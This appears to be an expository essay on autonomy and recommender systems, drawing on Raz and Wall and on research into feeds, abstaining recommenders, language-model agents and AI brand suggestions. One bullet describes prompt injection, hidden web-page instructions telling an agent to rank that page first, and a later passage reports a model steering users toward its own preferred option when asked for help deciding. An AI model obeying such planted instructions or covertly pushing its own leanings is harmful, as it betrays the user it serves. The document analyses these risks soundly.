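Moving up a level can also give Ana real influence. She can't pick the documentary if it isn't on her screen, but a request for films about her home town might put it there. Her influence depends on whether the higher level lets her correct the lower one, and a large number of settings doesn't guarantee that. If she can raise, lower or ignore each of Alexandria's 78 values, she has 3⁷⁸ combinations (more than 10³⁷), even without adjusting the strength of each, but none of them can show her a post that X didn't supply.

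The regress does harm when the same interest shapes every level. Suppose a platform wants Ana to keep watching, and offers her dozens of topics but no way to ask for three good items and then nothing. The long list of topics may keep her from noticing that this option is missing. The DSA Observatory proposes recommenders from other companies, which would give her an alternative. She would still have to choose one from a list, but competing companies are less likely to share a reason for leaving something out.

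Some omissions from a menu also matter more than others. A topic setting that lumps painting together with graphic design is a nuisance, but a feed with no way to stop could keep Ana up all night. To treat the second fault as more serious, the menu's designer needs a view of what people need to be able to choose, and has to form it before Ana uses the controls.

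## What range of options does an autonomous person need?

The philosopher Joseph Raz influentially argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomous people are part authors of their own lives. As Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz thought this requires the mental capacity to run one's life, an adequate number of significant options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

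### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

*Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II* (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2025) describes two imaginary characters Raz used to illustrate the need for options. One is a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has what he needs to survive and can make choices, but they are all trivial and soon over, such as whether to scratch the left or the right side of his nose. The other is a woman on a desert island who is hunted by a beast and needs all her strength and intelligence to stay alive.

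Neither the man nor the woman can lead an autonomous life. The man may make a thousand choices a day, but they are all trivial, so having many options isn't enough. The woman's choices matter a great deal, but they all serve her survival. An adequate range therefore has to include options that shape a life over years, and people need enough security to take them up.

A feed that offers only thrillers is a little like the pit, since Ana could spend all evening choosing among them and little would depend on what she chose. But she can leave the app, and trivial choices are fine in a life that also includes important ones.

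Raz also proposed a general test, which is that people must have options that let them sustain, throughout their lives, activities that together exercise all the capacities humans have an innate drive to use. They must also be able to choose not to develop any of these capacities. Raz mentions drives to move around, exercise our bodies, stimulate our senses, engage our imagination and affection, and occupy our minds. Culture channels these drives, so the options that satisfy them vary between societies.

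The test covers a lifetime, so one evening with only thrillers to choose from doesn't fail it. Ten years of only thrillers might, if Ana had nowhere else to look. The six items in her pool couldn't pass the test by themselves, however they were ordered, because unlike the walk along the river, none of them gets her to move around.

### Why more options are not always better

In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall asks which range of options is best for a person. He assumes that autonomy is one of several things that make a life go better, whether or not the person cares about it. He also assumes that some good options can't be ranked against each other.

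Wall first considers whether people need options at all. He imagines someone who has no control over her life but always gets what she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it. A recommender would put Ana in this position if it predicted her choices perfectly and started the right film without asking.

Wall thinks it would be a mistake to give people as many and as varied options as possible, even if someone could measure number and variety together. He gives two reasons. The first is that people need to be able to close off options. A couple who marry give up some possibilities, and making binding commitments is an important way of leading a life on one's own terms. Someone who insisted on keeping everyone's range of options as wide as possible would have to object to marriage, and would also have to object if Ana blocked the poker table for good.

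The other reason is that some options entice people away from their own plans. The extreme case is the song of the Sirens, which nobody who hears it can resist. Most temptations are weaker, but we can sometimes predict that an option will lead us somewhere we don't want to go. Adding such an option makes the set larger and more varied but may leave us less autonomous. Wall doesn't conclude that a curator should remove everything enticing, because people also need to be able to revise their plans, and a new way of living may also entice them at first.

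Wall looks at the quality of the options, which has two aspects. The first is how well they fit the person's own view of what is worth doing, now and perhaps in the near future. If nothing in the set engages her, it won't serve her autonomy, however good the options are. The second is how worthwhile the options really are. If she finds two sets equally appealing but one contains more valuable activities, Wall considers that set better, even though both would let her be equally autonomous.

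### The family farmer

Wall thinks the Old Order Amish could pass Raz's test, because their communities let people move around, use their imagination and occupy their minds, though he doesn't think such communities support autonomy. A longer list of drives might solve this. His deeper objection is that the test concerns capacities everyone shares, while people also have their own talents and histories.

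Other philosophers list basic areas in which everyone needs a choice, such as politics, intimate relationships, friends and work. Wall objects that such a list can also miss what a particular person needs. He describes a man who has organised his life around a family farm. If market pressure drives such farms out of business, the man may still have dozens of other jobs to choose from, but he can no longer lead the life he chose. Wall calls such an option vital. Raz himself had noted that the longer and more deeply people commit to a project, the harder it is to replace.

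Vital options give people a reason to resist change, but openness to new ways of living is a reason to welcome it. Wall suspects that no set of options could be adequate for everyone in a modern society. A similar conflict arises when redesigning a feed helps new users find things but makes it harder for others to find a series they have followed for years.

He also asks why we should settle for an adequate range when a better one is possible. Even if Henry already has enough options, we have a reason to offer him another that would engage him if we care about his autonomy. The reason may not be decisive, because providing the option burdens someone. An interest in an option becomes a claim to it only if it is important enough to justify imposing duties on others. The farmer may have no claim to expensive support, but Wall thinks a society that refuses it should admit that it has left him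 without something he needs to be autonomous.

On a screen with three places, each added item replaces another. Wall accepts that some good options can't be ranked, so aiming for the best slate may still not produce a single answer. The documentary and the language lesson could be two such options.

### Is autonomy valuable only in pursuit of the good?

Raz wrote that "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good", a claim Wall calls the autonomy/value link. Raz also thought that the only options autonomy requires are morally acceptable ones. Penner explains that, on Raz's view, a state can remove some bad options without making anyone's autonomy less valuable, provided it respects basic liberties.

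The argument for the link begins with the claim that people usually pursue a goal because they think it is worth pursuing. Raz imagines someone who counts pebbles on a beach, believing there is something good about it. If there isn't, this person wanted to do something worthwhile but isn't doing so, and more opportunities to count pebbles won't help. The link also explains why freedom of religion matters more than freedom to be cruel to animals, which we couldn't tell by counting freedoms. Few people would say that a fraud made a swindler's life better because he thought of it himself.

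But someone might want to count pebbles without believing it worthwhile, and might benefit simply from getting what they want. Wall leaves this possibility open. He also accepts, following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, that turning down an option can be part of autonomy. Someone who deliberately passes up a worthless option for a good one has decided both what to do and what not to do. This is a weak reason to add worthless options, though, because people always have plenty of chances to choose badly.

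*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that two of Raz's claims are "too strong": that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, and that bad options don't matter. Wall largely accepts the first claim but denies that it makes bad options irrelevant. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, and Gauguin has no claim to an option that involves wronging others. But painting is worthwhile and he has devoted himself to it, so Wall thinks the opportunity to go matters to his autonomy. Gauguin is pursuing something good in a bad way, which the first claim doesn't rule out.

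The Gauguin example works against Raz's claim that only morally acceptable options matter, but it doesn't support counting options that have nothing good about them. Gauguin needs the chance to paint, and taking it involves doing wrong. Anyone using the example to defend poker would have to say what good comes with the game.

Some people think autonomy can matter even when it doesn't benefit the person who has it. For example, they think a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment even if the treatment would be better for the patient. Wall sets this view aside because he is interested in well-being. The view implies that nobody should stop Ana from playing poker just because it is a waste of time, but respecting her decision doesn't require a platform to suggest the game to her.

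### Filling Ana's three places

Turning Raz's and Wall's accounts into rules for choosing three options to show on a screen takes some interpretation, because they weren't writing about that problem. Suppose Ana enjoys thrillers, is fond of her home town and has never thought about learning a language. She finds poker tempting but considers it a waste of time.

| Rule | Language lesson | Poker table | Resulting slate |
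|---|---|---|---|
| Offer as many kinds of item as possible | Allowed | Allowed | Any three of the four kinds |
| Exercise every human capacity, by worthwhile means | In, at least on some evenings | Out, if it isn't worthwhile | Thriller, documentary, lesson |
| Cover the basic areas of life | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Offer what Ana considers worthwhile | Out | Out | Two thrillers, documentary |
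| Weigh her view together with real value | In, if it might engage her | Out, unless it has some value she has missed | Thriller, documentary, and the lesson or a second thriller |
| Put vital options first | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

The link between autonomy and value excludes poker. Raz's list of capacities doesn't exclude it by itself, since the game occupies the mind. The rule about basic areas of life doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns things like work and politics, and hardly any evening's entertainment is that important.

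Small changes to Ana's life would change the results. If she had spent three years learning her grandmother's language, the lesson might be vital to her, and a curator who dropped it for another thriller would be interfering with a project she had chosen. If she played poker for pennies every week with a brother who lives abroad, the game would be part of their relationship. A platform that removes poker for every user treats her the same as someone who is trying to stop gambling.

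The rules differ most in how they treat the lesson. Ana sees no value in it, but only because she has never considered it. A second thriller nearly identical to the first adds little, so she would lose almost nothing if the lesson sometimes took third place, and she might find something she likes. She would be free to ignore it.

The same argument would support offering poker if she had never considered that either, since it too might engage her. To offer the language lesson but not poker, the curator would then have to judge that learning a language is more worthwhile, or at least less likely to harm her.

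### Options that exist but never appear

Ana can find all six items through search, whatever her screen shows. But if she doesn't know what to search for, it seems too generous to say that she has six options.

*Representations of what's possible reflect others' epistemic states* (Kirfel, Mandelkern and Phillips, 2025) begins with Chris McCandless, a young man who was trapped in the Alaskan wilderness in the early 1990s when a river he had crossed flooded. There was a hand-operated cable car about half a mile downstream, but he didn't know about it, so he returned to his camp to wait for rescue and died there. The cable car was available in one sense, but many people would still say he had no choice.

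They tested this intuition with sixteen invented situations. In one, a man is lost in the mountains, five miles from a town. Some participants read that he knew about the town, and others read that he didn't. One group of 420 people listed things the characters could do and rated how probable, moral and normal each would be. Another 401 people judged whether a character had to do what he did.

People were less inclined to say a character had to do something if there were probably better alternatives. Their judgments matched the alternatives listed for a character with the same knowledge more closely than those listed for a character who knew either more or less. So people seem to take ignorance into account when they judge what someone could have done. The experiments don't prove that they are right to do so, and Kirfel and colleagues leave open how ignorance affects these judgments.

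Raz's test is another reason to think that awareness matters. He wanted people to be able to decline to develop a capacity, and Ana hasn't declined a lesson she doesn't know about. But if only the options in front of us counted, a library would offer a reader only the shelf she was facing. It seems more reasonable to count an option if the person knows that such things exist and could find one without much trouble.

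By that standard, showing Ana the documentary matters more than showing her the lesson. She surely knows that language lessons exist and could find one in a minute, but it may never occur to her that someone has made a film about her home town.

### Can a user get an item recommended?

Computer scientists have studied the related question of whether a user could get the system to recommend an item by changing her behaviour. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines an item as reachable for a user if some permitted change to her ratings would cause the system to recommend it, and as available if at least one user can reach it.

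An item can be in the catalogue without being available in this sense. Suppose a simple model represents each item by a list of numbers and treats the documentary as exactly halfway between a thriller and the language lesson. Its predicted rating is then always the average of theirs:

Score(documentary) = ½ × score(thriller) + ½ × score(lesson)

An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from, so the documentary can at best tie for the highest score, whatever Ana's tastes are. If the system recommends three items instead of only the top one, the documentary could still be among them.

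Dean and colleagues examined models of this type with 10,681 films. For users who had seen fewer than 100 films, they could confirm only about 60 per cent of films as available under the simplest model, compared with about 99 per cent under the most complex models. The films they could not confirm as available tended to be less popular, and a film has little chance of becoming popular if nobody sees it.

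These models are now old, but newer ones also favour popular items. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (Sun, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a generative recommender by checking whether the film each user watched next was among the model's top hundred. It was about 26 per cent of the time for films in the least popular quarter, and 69 per cent for those in the most popular quarter. A different design that could score every film directly did only slightly better, at 26 and 70 per cent.

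Zou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ReSID*, traced where generative recommenders lose rare items. These recommenders build an item's code in steps and, to save computing time, keep only the most promising partial codes at each step. In a test that kept twenty, the recommender lost the exact code of about 90 per cent of the rare items that users went on to choose, compared with 59 per cent of the popular ones. When the researchers also accepted items whose codes differed in up to three of six places, the share of these rare items that the recommender could still find rose from about 10 to 42 per cent. Alibaba now uses a system based on this work. The system increased the share of views going to rarer items by 4 per cent and advertising revenue by 1.3 per cent.

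Adding randomness can help too. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) reports that it gave users more influence over their own recommendations, but could also give other people more influence over those recommendations.

An item can be reachable in this technical sense without being a real option. Ana might get the documentary by re-rating forty films, but she has no way of knowing which ones. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) describes its measure, the highest probability with which a user could get an item recommended, as an upper limit. A low figure means the feed is unlikely to recommend the item whatever the user does, but users may never find an item even when its figure is high.

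### Does a curator owe as much as a state?

Raz was mainly concerned with the state, which influences almost everything people can do and is hard to leave. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000), for instance, uses his idea of an adequate range to justify protecting the environment. A single company has less responsibility for providing an adequate range, because adequacy depends on all the options open to a person, wherever they come from. No one supplier has to provide them all, so a chess app doesn't wrong anyone by leaving out other activities, such as hiking.

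Wall's distinction between interests and claims supports this. Ana may have an interest in seeing the lesson, but she has a claim against the platform only if that interest is strong enough to justify the burden the claim would impose. As long as she also has friends, a library and a search engine, the platform's operator can reasonably reply that she doesn't depend on the platform.

The reply is weaker if Ana hears about nearly everything she might do with an evening from one feed. Asheim made the same point about towns where the library was the only real source of books. The reply is also weaker if several feeds use similar models, since each could leave out the lesson because Ana might see it on another, and she would then see it on none of them.

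Wall argues that losing an option through someone's interference usually reduces the value of a person's range only slightly more than losing it by accident, though interference can also be wrong for other reasons. Ana's range shrinks by the same amount whether a rough estimate at the candidate stage removes the lesson or a platform employee hides it on purpose.

Intent matters more for independence, which Raz treated as a separate condition. Polanowska-Sygulska doubts that his ideal of autonomy still fits a world where platforms filter what people see and reward them with more of the same. She relies on critical books by Siva Vaidhyanathan and Shoshana Zuboff, though experiments on feeds have had more mixed results. But if a platform hid the lesson to keep Ana watching thrillers, it would be manipulating her, and the fact that the library teaches languages wouldn't excuse it.

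## How would a recommender that protects autonomy work?

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) discusses three threats to autonomy: recommender systems may manipulate people, reshape their identity, and weaken their knowledge and critical thinking.

Friends and surroundings influence what people choose, so influence alone isn't manipulation. Bonicalzi and colleagues worry about systems that override what a person wants by questionable means, such as exploiting a mental weakness or hiding who benefits. They also distinguish governing oneself from having the right to be treated as capable of it. If Ana sees through a clickbait headline, she still governs herself, but the publisher has tried to exploit her.

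The threat to identity comes from sorting people into groups with similar tastes. If a feed treats Ana as a thriller fan for long enough, she may start to think of herself as one, even though thrillers never mattered much to her. But people often misjudge their own tastes, so a feed can also reveal something true about them, as it did for the journalist in Brown's example.

Recommendations can spread falsehoods, or show people so much similar material that they lose practice in questioning their views. But nobody has time to check everything, and Bonicalzi and colleagues regard trusting a good source as part of thinking for oneself. A recommender that selects reliable sources could therefore support autonomy.

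### Measuring autonomy or designing for it

In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) wants to measure how recommenders affect autonomy and use the results to improve the recommenders. He relies on self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people do well when they satisfy three needs: autonomy, competence and good relationships. Autonomy here means having flexibility and control over what one does and how it turns out.

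Psychologists measure autonomy with a questionnaire called the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It covers whether people act in line with their own values (self-congruence), whether they reflect on their experiences and motives (interest-taking), and how well they resist control by others. The questionnaire measures a trait of individuals, but Varshney proposes averaging many users' answers to assess a recommender. Engineers could then train the system with human feedback, much as they train language models.

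Varshney reports no experiment. A convincing one would have to assign people to recommenders at random, because a platform might attract users who were already independent. One feed may also do little to change a lasting trait. And if engineers trained a system to raise the scores, it might learn to make people feel in control without giving them any control, because people who don't notice manipulation won't report it.

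The theory behind the questionnaire includes a view of what is good for people, even though the questionnaire itself contains no judgment about thrillers or language lessons. The theory's supporters can cite studies linking autonomy with mental health, creativity and persistence in several cultures, but they still have to assume that these are signs of a life going well.

del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, start earlier, when engineers are still deciding what to build. They use value sensitive design, a method for working out how a technology affects human values and reducing the harm. Their account of autonomy is procedural, which means that it concerns how people arrive at their choices and not what they choose. It has two components: competence, roughly the ability to make decisions, and authenticity, which requires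 that a person's motives are really her own.

They organise the results as a value hierarchy and apply it to an imaginary recommender. KInIT's *Project HERMES*, which used a similar method in workshops, describes four levels: values, norms, design requirements and technical solutions. For Ana's feed, a designer might fill them in like this:

| Value | Norm | Design requirement | Technical solution |
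|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ana should understand her choice | Explain why each item appears | A short note under each item |
| Authenticity | The feed should follow interests she accepts as hers | Let her inspect and reject inferred interests | An editable list of topics |

The designer must use judgment at every step, since many features could serve the same norm. In KInIT's workshops, business participants emphasised the organisation's goals, while outside participants cared more about users' well-being and effects on society. Developers preferred values they could easily build into software, such as accuracy and transparency. A team could therefore set out to support authenticity and end up building explanations because they are easier to program. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that an explanation may satisfy users without accurately describing how the system works.

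A procedural account requires a standard of competence, even though it doesn't require anyone to decide whether thrillers are worthwhile. If Ana is half asleep when she asks for another episode, the designer needs to have decided how alert she must be for the request to count.

### A recommender that sometimes makes no suggestion

A recommender can also leave a decision to the user by making no suggestion. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes a recommender for leisure trips that abstains when a suggestion may leave the user worse off. Uğurel and Yabe chose travel because people can't get back the time and money they spend on a disappointing trip.

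They define the net utility of an activity as

U = V − C + e

where V is the benefit of the activity, C is the cost of getting there and e covers whatever the system can't predict. Before it suggests anything, the system applies one of two criteria:

- **Positive utility probability:** Pr(U ≥ 0) ≥ α. The chance that the activity is at least worth the journey must reach a threshold α.
- **Regret minimisation:** E[max Uⱼ − U] ≤ t. The activity's expected shortfall compared with the best one available must not exceed a tolerance t.

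If the prediction errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability in the first criterion is about Φ((V − C)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The system estimates regret by subtracting an activity's estimated net utility from that of the best candidate.

Suppose Ana wants to go out and σ is 0.4. The system has three candidates:

| Candidate | Benefit | Cost | Net utility | Chance it is worth the journey | Estimated regret |
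|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz club across the city | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Concert in the centre | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.2 |
| Café nearby | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 84% | 0 |

A recommender that ranks by benefit alone would suggest the jazz club. With α at 0.6, the club fails and the system suggests the concert. It chooses the concert over the café, which has higher net utility, because it ranks the remaining candidates by benefit. A regret tolerance of 0.1 would rule out the concert too and leave only the café.

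If the jazz club were the only place open, the probability criterion would make the system abstain. But the club would pass the regret criterion, because with no better candidate, estimated regret would be zero. The best candidate always passes when the system estimates regret this way. The formal definition is stricter because it accounts for the chance that Ana would have preferred another candidate.

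A very cautious system helps little because it rarely makes suggestions. Suppose a system makes a suggestion half the time, its suggestions are worth 0.4 on average, and people's own choices are worth 0.1. The overall average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. If a stricter threshold raises the average value of its suggestions to 0.5 but the system makes them only a fifth of the time, the overall average falls to 0.18. Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under certain assumptions, there is exactly one best level of strictness.

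The researchers tested the criteria on 250 simulated travellers in a simulated city, because real data can't show what people would have experienced without a recommendation. The system learned from feedback for 59 days, and the researchers assessed it on day 60. The table gives averages over five runs. "Worse off" means a traveller would have done better without the recommender.

| Recommender | Mean net utility | Trips not worth the cost | Travellers worse off | No suggestion made |
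|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – | 100% |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| Probability criterion, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% | 62.0% |
| Regret criterion, t = 0.94 | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% | 40.9% |

The regret criterion closed about 53 per cent of the gap in mean utility between the standard recommender and the one with perfect knowledge of travellers' preferences. It also reduced the share of travellers who were worse off by about a fifth. Uğurel and Yabe describe these gains as roughly two-thirds and 30 per cent, which their own figures don't support. Even the recommender with perfect knowledge left more than a quarter of travellers worse off, because it ignored traffic and what people would have chosen themselves.

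The simulation shows that abstaining can help if people behave as the model assumes, but the researchers have not compared the simulated travellers with real people. The threshold also matters. The researchers also tested α at 0.3, which would allow the system to recommend the jazz club even though it predicts that Ana would regret going.

Uğurel and Yabe do not define autonomy. Their system protects it only in the sense that people choose for themselves when the system abstains. The system does need a measure of welfare, and it uses the person's own satisfaction minus the cost of travel. A visit to a sick relative might score badly on this measure and still be worth making. The model also counts all travel against an outing, so it would mark down Ana's walk along the river even though the walking is its purpose.

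### Agents that follow goals in ordinary words

A system that learns from Ana's satisfaction still has to infer what she cares about. In a paper originally titled *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose replacing platforms' recommenders with agents, which are language models that can browse the web and operate other software. Ana could explain to her agent what she cares about. She might ask for one relaxing film a week and any news about her home town, and the agent would search many sites instead of one platform's pool.

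They want to protect attentional agency, which means directing one's attention deliberately and for reasons. The agent should follow considered preferences, which they define as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. It would keep a written account of Ana's preferences that she could read and correct, along with a record of what she had already seen. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and emphasises that the agents could learn people's values by talking with them, without tracking their behaviour.

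Lazar and colleagues name four obstacles:

- **Finding candidates.** A platform can search its own database, but an independent agent has to find items elsewhere. If every agent relied on the same index of the web, the index's owner could become as powerful as a platform. Small models on people's own devices might do some of the work.
- **Computing costs.** Engineers have spent two decades making ordinary recommenders efficient, and language models need much more computation. Lazar and colleagues expect the difference to shrink.
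- **Modelling preferences.** Language models had not yet shown that they could keep a stable picture of someone's values over a long period. In one study they cite, though, written profiles of users worked about as well as an established statistical method.
- **Prompt injection.** Someone can hide instructions to the agent in a web page, for example telling it to put that page first. In 2025 no language model system was immune, and a hijacked agent would know a great deal about its user.

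Lazar and colleagues think researchers can overcome all four, but they have not built and tested a complete system. They also admit there is no easy way to spare users the effort of explaining themselves. In the Bonsai study, some people who tried writing their own feeds found this hard.

Lazar and colleagues want agents to consider societal values, such as support for democratic debate, as well as Ana's own goals. They also mention nudging people in line with such values. Somebody would have to choose those values, and Ana may not share them.

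### Whose agent is it?

An agent that understands Ana perfectly could use what it knows to sell her things. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) therefore distinguish platform agents, which serve the company that controls them, from agent advocates, which serve only the user. They compare an advocate to a lawyer representing one client, whereas today's platforms are intermediaries that take a cut from both sides.

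In this proposal, people are autonomous when they are not at the mercy of an intermediary. If Ana can reach film-makers only through one company, that company has power over her even if it treats her well. With her own agent, she could combine several feeds or switch services without starting again.

Kapoor and colleagues think the market will produce mostly platform agents unless governments intervene. They call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. They also want common technical and safety standards, and rules to stop platforms from blocking other people's agents. Their plan includes credentials that could certify that an agent has a duty to its user.

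Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company selling advocates would face the same temptations as a platform and might later stop siding with users. Many users may also prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, and researchers are far from knowing how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. Kapoor and colleagues still argue that even a partial move towards advocates would reduce the harm. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a large scale.

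Even if the platform has no influence over a recommendation, the underlying model may have leanings that steer the user's decision. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tests for this by forcing a model to pick a side, then comparing how it responds to different requests. In one case, Qwen3.8-27B favoured REST over GraphQL (both are ways for programs to exchange data). It wrote a good argument for GraphQL when a user who leaned towards GraphQL asked for one, but made the case for REST when the same user asked for help deciding. Models from different companies varied widely in how they handled such requests.

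Kapoor and colleagues say that an advocate should act in the user's interests, but the comparison with a lawyer also leaves open what it should do if Ana's instructions go against her interests. A lawyer normally follows the client's instructions, while a guardian may overrule them for the person's own good.

### Attention as a moral skill

Even a loyal agent that always picked the right items might not be enough to protect autonomy. Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that paying attention well is a moral skill, and that people may lose it if a system directs their attention for them.

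They assess attention by what people attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. In their example, a swimmer notices a small child struggling in the water, which is the right thing to attend to. But the swimmer might attend too little, because they are too absorbed in lap times to respond quickly, or in the wrong way, because they have to make an effort to stay focused. A babysitter might also attend to the child, and watch closely, but for the wrong reason, fear of legal trouble.

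Autonomy takes practice, like other skills, and the tools people use can strengthen or weaken it. Someone who always follows a map on a phone may get lost when the battery dies. Similarly, if Ana reads a depressed friend's posts only because her feed shows them, she may forget the friend when the posts stop appearing. If she uses the feed because she cares about her friend, she will probably notice that the posts have stopped and call.

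The evidence that recommenders cause this loss of skill is indirect. Schuster and Lazar cite research in which people who often used several media at once were more easily distracted, but being easily distracted may also lead people to use media that way. Their argument about reasons doesn't depend on such studies. It implies that a good recommender should sometimes let users look for themselves, perhaps by asking Ana which friends she wants to keep up with and reminding her to check on them.

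This proposal relies more openly than the others on a view of what matters. Schuster and Lazar hold that friends and fellow citizens owe each other attention, whether or not they feel like giving it. Their account explains why a friend's bad news should come before a celebrity story. It offers less guidance for a free evening when nobody needs Ana's help.

### Fewer thrillers last month, a thriller tonight

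Suppose that last month Ana asked for fewer thrillers, and tonight she asks for one. The recommender can grant both requests if tonight's thriller would still leave her monthly total lower than it used to be. But if she has already watched as many this month as she used to, it has to set one of the requests aside.

Someone has to decide which of Ana's requests counts as evidence of her welfare before the system can apply Uğurel and Yabe's criteria. Say the system values Ana's time at 0.5, with a σ of 0.3. If it relies on tonight's request, it might estimate the benefit of a thriller at 0.8, which gives an 84 per cent chance that the film is worth her time. If it relies on last month's, it might estimate 0.2, and the chance falls to 16 per cent. With α at 0.6, it would suggest a thriller in the first case and abstain in the second.

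The other proposals have the same problem. Varshney's questionnaire could be used to compare two policies across thousands of users, but not to decide which of Ana's requests to follow. On del Valle and Lara's account, she may have been more competent last month, when she was rested, but tonight's request may be just as authentic. Lazar and colleagues' condition of sufficient self-control seems to favour last month's request, unless she made it in a fit of guilt that she has since got over. Loyalty to Ana wouldn't help an agent advocate choose between the requests, because she made both.

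Philosophers disagree about which of a person's attitudes represent her own point of view. Bonicalzi and colleagues contrast Harry Frankfurt, who emphasised desires, with Gary Watson, who emphasised judgments about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman, who emphasised long-term plans. Suppose Ana wants to watch a thriller tonight and is happy to want that, but still thinks a language lesson would be a better use of the evening. She also plans to take three lessons a week and has finished this week's.

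| What has authority | Ana's attitude tonight | Request to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Desires she is content to act on | She doesn't mind wanting a thriller | Tonight's |
| Judgments about what is worth doing | She thinks a lesson would be better | Last month's |
| Long-term plans | She has done her three lessons | Tonight's |

If Ana had skipped her lessons this week, the third answer would change but the first would not. All three accounts are procedural in that they depend only on Ana's own attitudes. They still give different answers about what she should see, so a designer can't just program the software to respect her choices.

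The recommender could remind her of last month's request and ask whether she still wants the film. This is probably the best it can do in most cases, but it gives the final say to what she wants now. If she had written last month that she wanted no thrillers "even if I ask for one", she was trying to stop a later wish from overriding her request. A reminder can also put pressure on her, depending on how the designer words it.

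A defender of procedural accounts can reply that putting Ana's plans ahead of her passing wishes settles which has authority, not what is good for her. Similarly, a company's rules determine who may sign a contract without determining which contracts are profitable. A rule that gives plans priority would work the same way if Ana had asked for fewer documentaries last month and wanted one tonight, so the designer doesn't need an opinion about thrillers.

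The reply seems right about thrillers, but the designer also needs a reason to prefer one rule of authority to another. If they give plans priority because they think a planned life is better than a spontaneous one, they are relying on a view of the good after all. They might instead argue that people can't carry out any long project unless their earlier decisions have some weight. That reason is acceptable to people with very different goals, though less so to someone who doesn't want long projects.

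The reply also works only for accounts that depend solely on Ana's own attitudes. A weakness of these accounts, as Bonicalzi and colleagues point out, is that a manipulated person may wholeheartedly endorse desires someone else has given her. If years of recommendations had made Ana content to want thrillers, Frankfurt's test would still favour tonight's request. Other accounts avoid this problem by also requiring that a person can recognise and respond to good reasons. But to apply such a test in Ana's case, the designer would need to know what counts as a good reason to watch a thriller.

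## Which options do AI assistants name, and why those?

An assistant that knew which of a user's requests to follow would still have to come up with options to suggest. The term "generated set" for the few options it names comes from Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They point out that nobody directly curates this set, whereas a manager decides what goes on a shop's shelf.

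### Where the names come from

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities come from patterns in the model's training text. If people who write about drills often mention DeWalt, that name becomes a likely continuation of a sentence that recommends a drill.

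Other text that the model receives along with the request also changes the probabilities, and much of it can come from a web search. OpenAI says its shopping research feature reads product pages directly and avoids "low-quality or spammy sites", and it offers shops a procedure for making sure they can appear. Commercial deals also affect what a search can find. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements that give them real-time access to Reddit.

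The company that runs the assistant (the operator) can add instructions the user never sees, such as a request to favour certain airlines. Saved notes about the user can also change which options the assistant names, as in OpenAI's example of a dog owner who dislikes clowns.

The random draw is one reason identical requests get different answers. Suppose Ana asks for one idea for the evening, and the model gives a thriller a probability of 0.5, a walk 0.3 and a museum 0.2. If she asks twice, the chance of getting the same idea both times is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. In a longer list, each suggestion depends on the ones before it, so two lists that start differently can diverge further. The search results may also have changed between the two requests.

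An AI assistant can drop an option at several points before the user sees anything. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, separate the needs a user states, the assumptions a model adds, the candidates it lists, the ones it filters out and its final choice. In their example, a parent wants a car with six seats for at most $20,000, and either an SUV or a minivan would do. If the model turns this into "SUV only", it rules out every minivan before comparing any cars. It might also infer from a remark about harsh winters that the car must have all-wheel drive. The parent could correct either mistake, but may see only the name of the recommended car and not the assumptions behind it.

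### Five brands in 240 lists

Because the lists vary, a single answer doesn't show how often an assistant names a brand. Malthouse and colleagues therefore repeat the request many times and calculate the brand recommendation probability:

BRP@k = lists with the brand among the first k recommendations ÷ all lists

Researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to name up to five brands in each of five product categories. They asked each model 40 times per category, which produced 240 lists for each category. They switched off web search and gave the models no information about a user, so the names came from training and the wording of the request.

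For cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi each had a BRP@5 of 1, which means that all five were on every list:

- Places available: 240 lists × 5 places = 1,200
- Places taken by the five brands: 5 brands × 240 lists = 1,200
- Places left for all other brands: 0

Craftsman and Black+Decker, two large, established brands, never appeared. If the models had spread the places evenly over ten brands, each brand would have appeared on half the lists.

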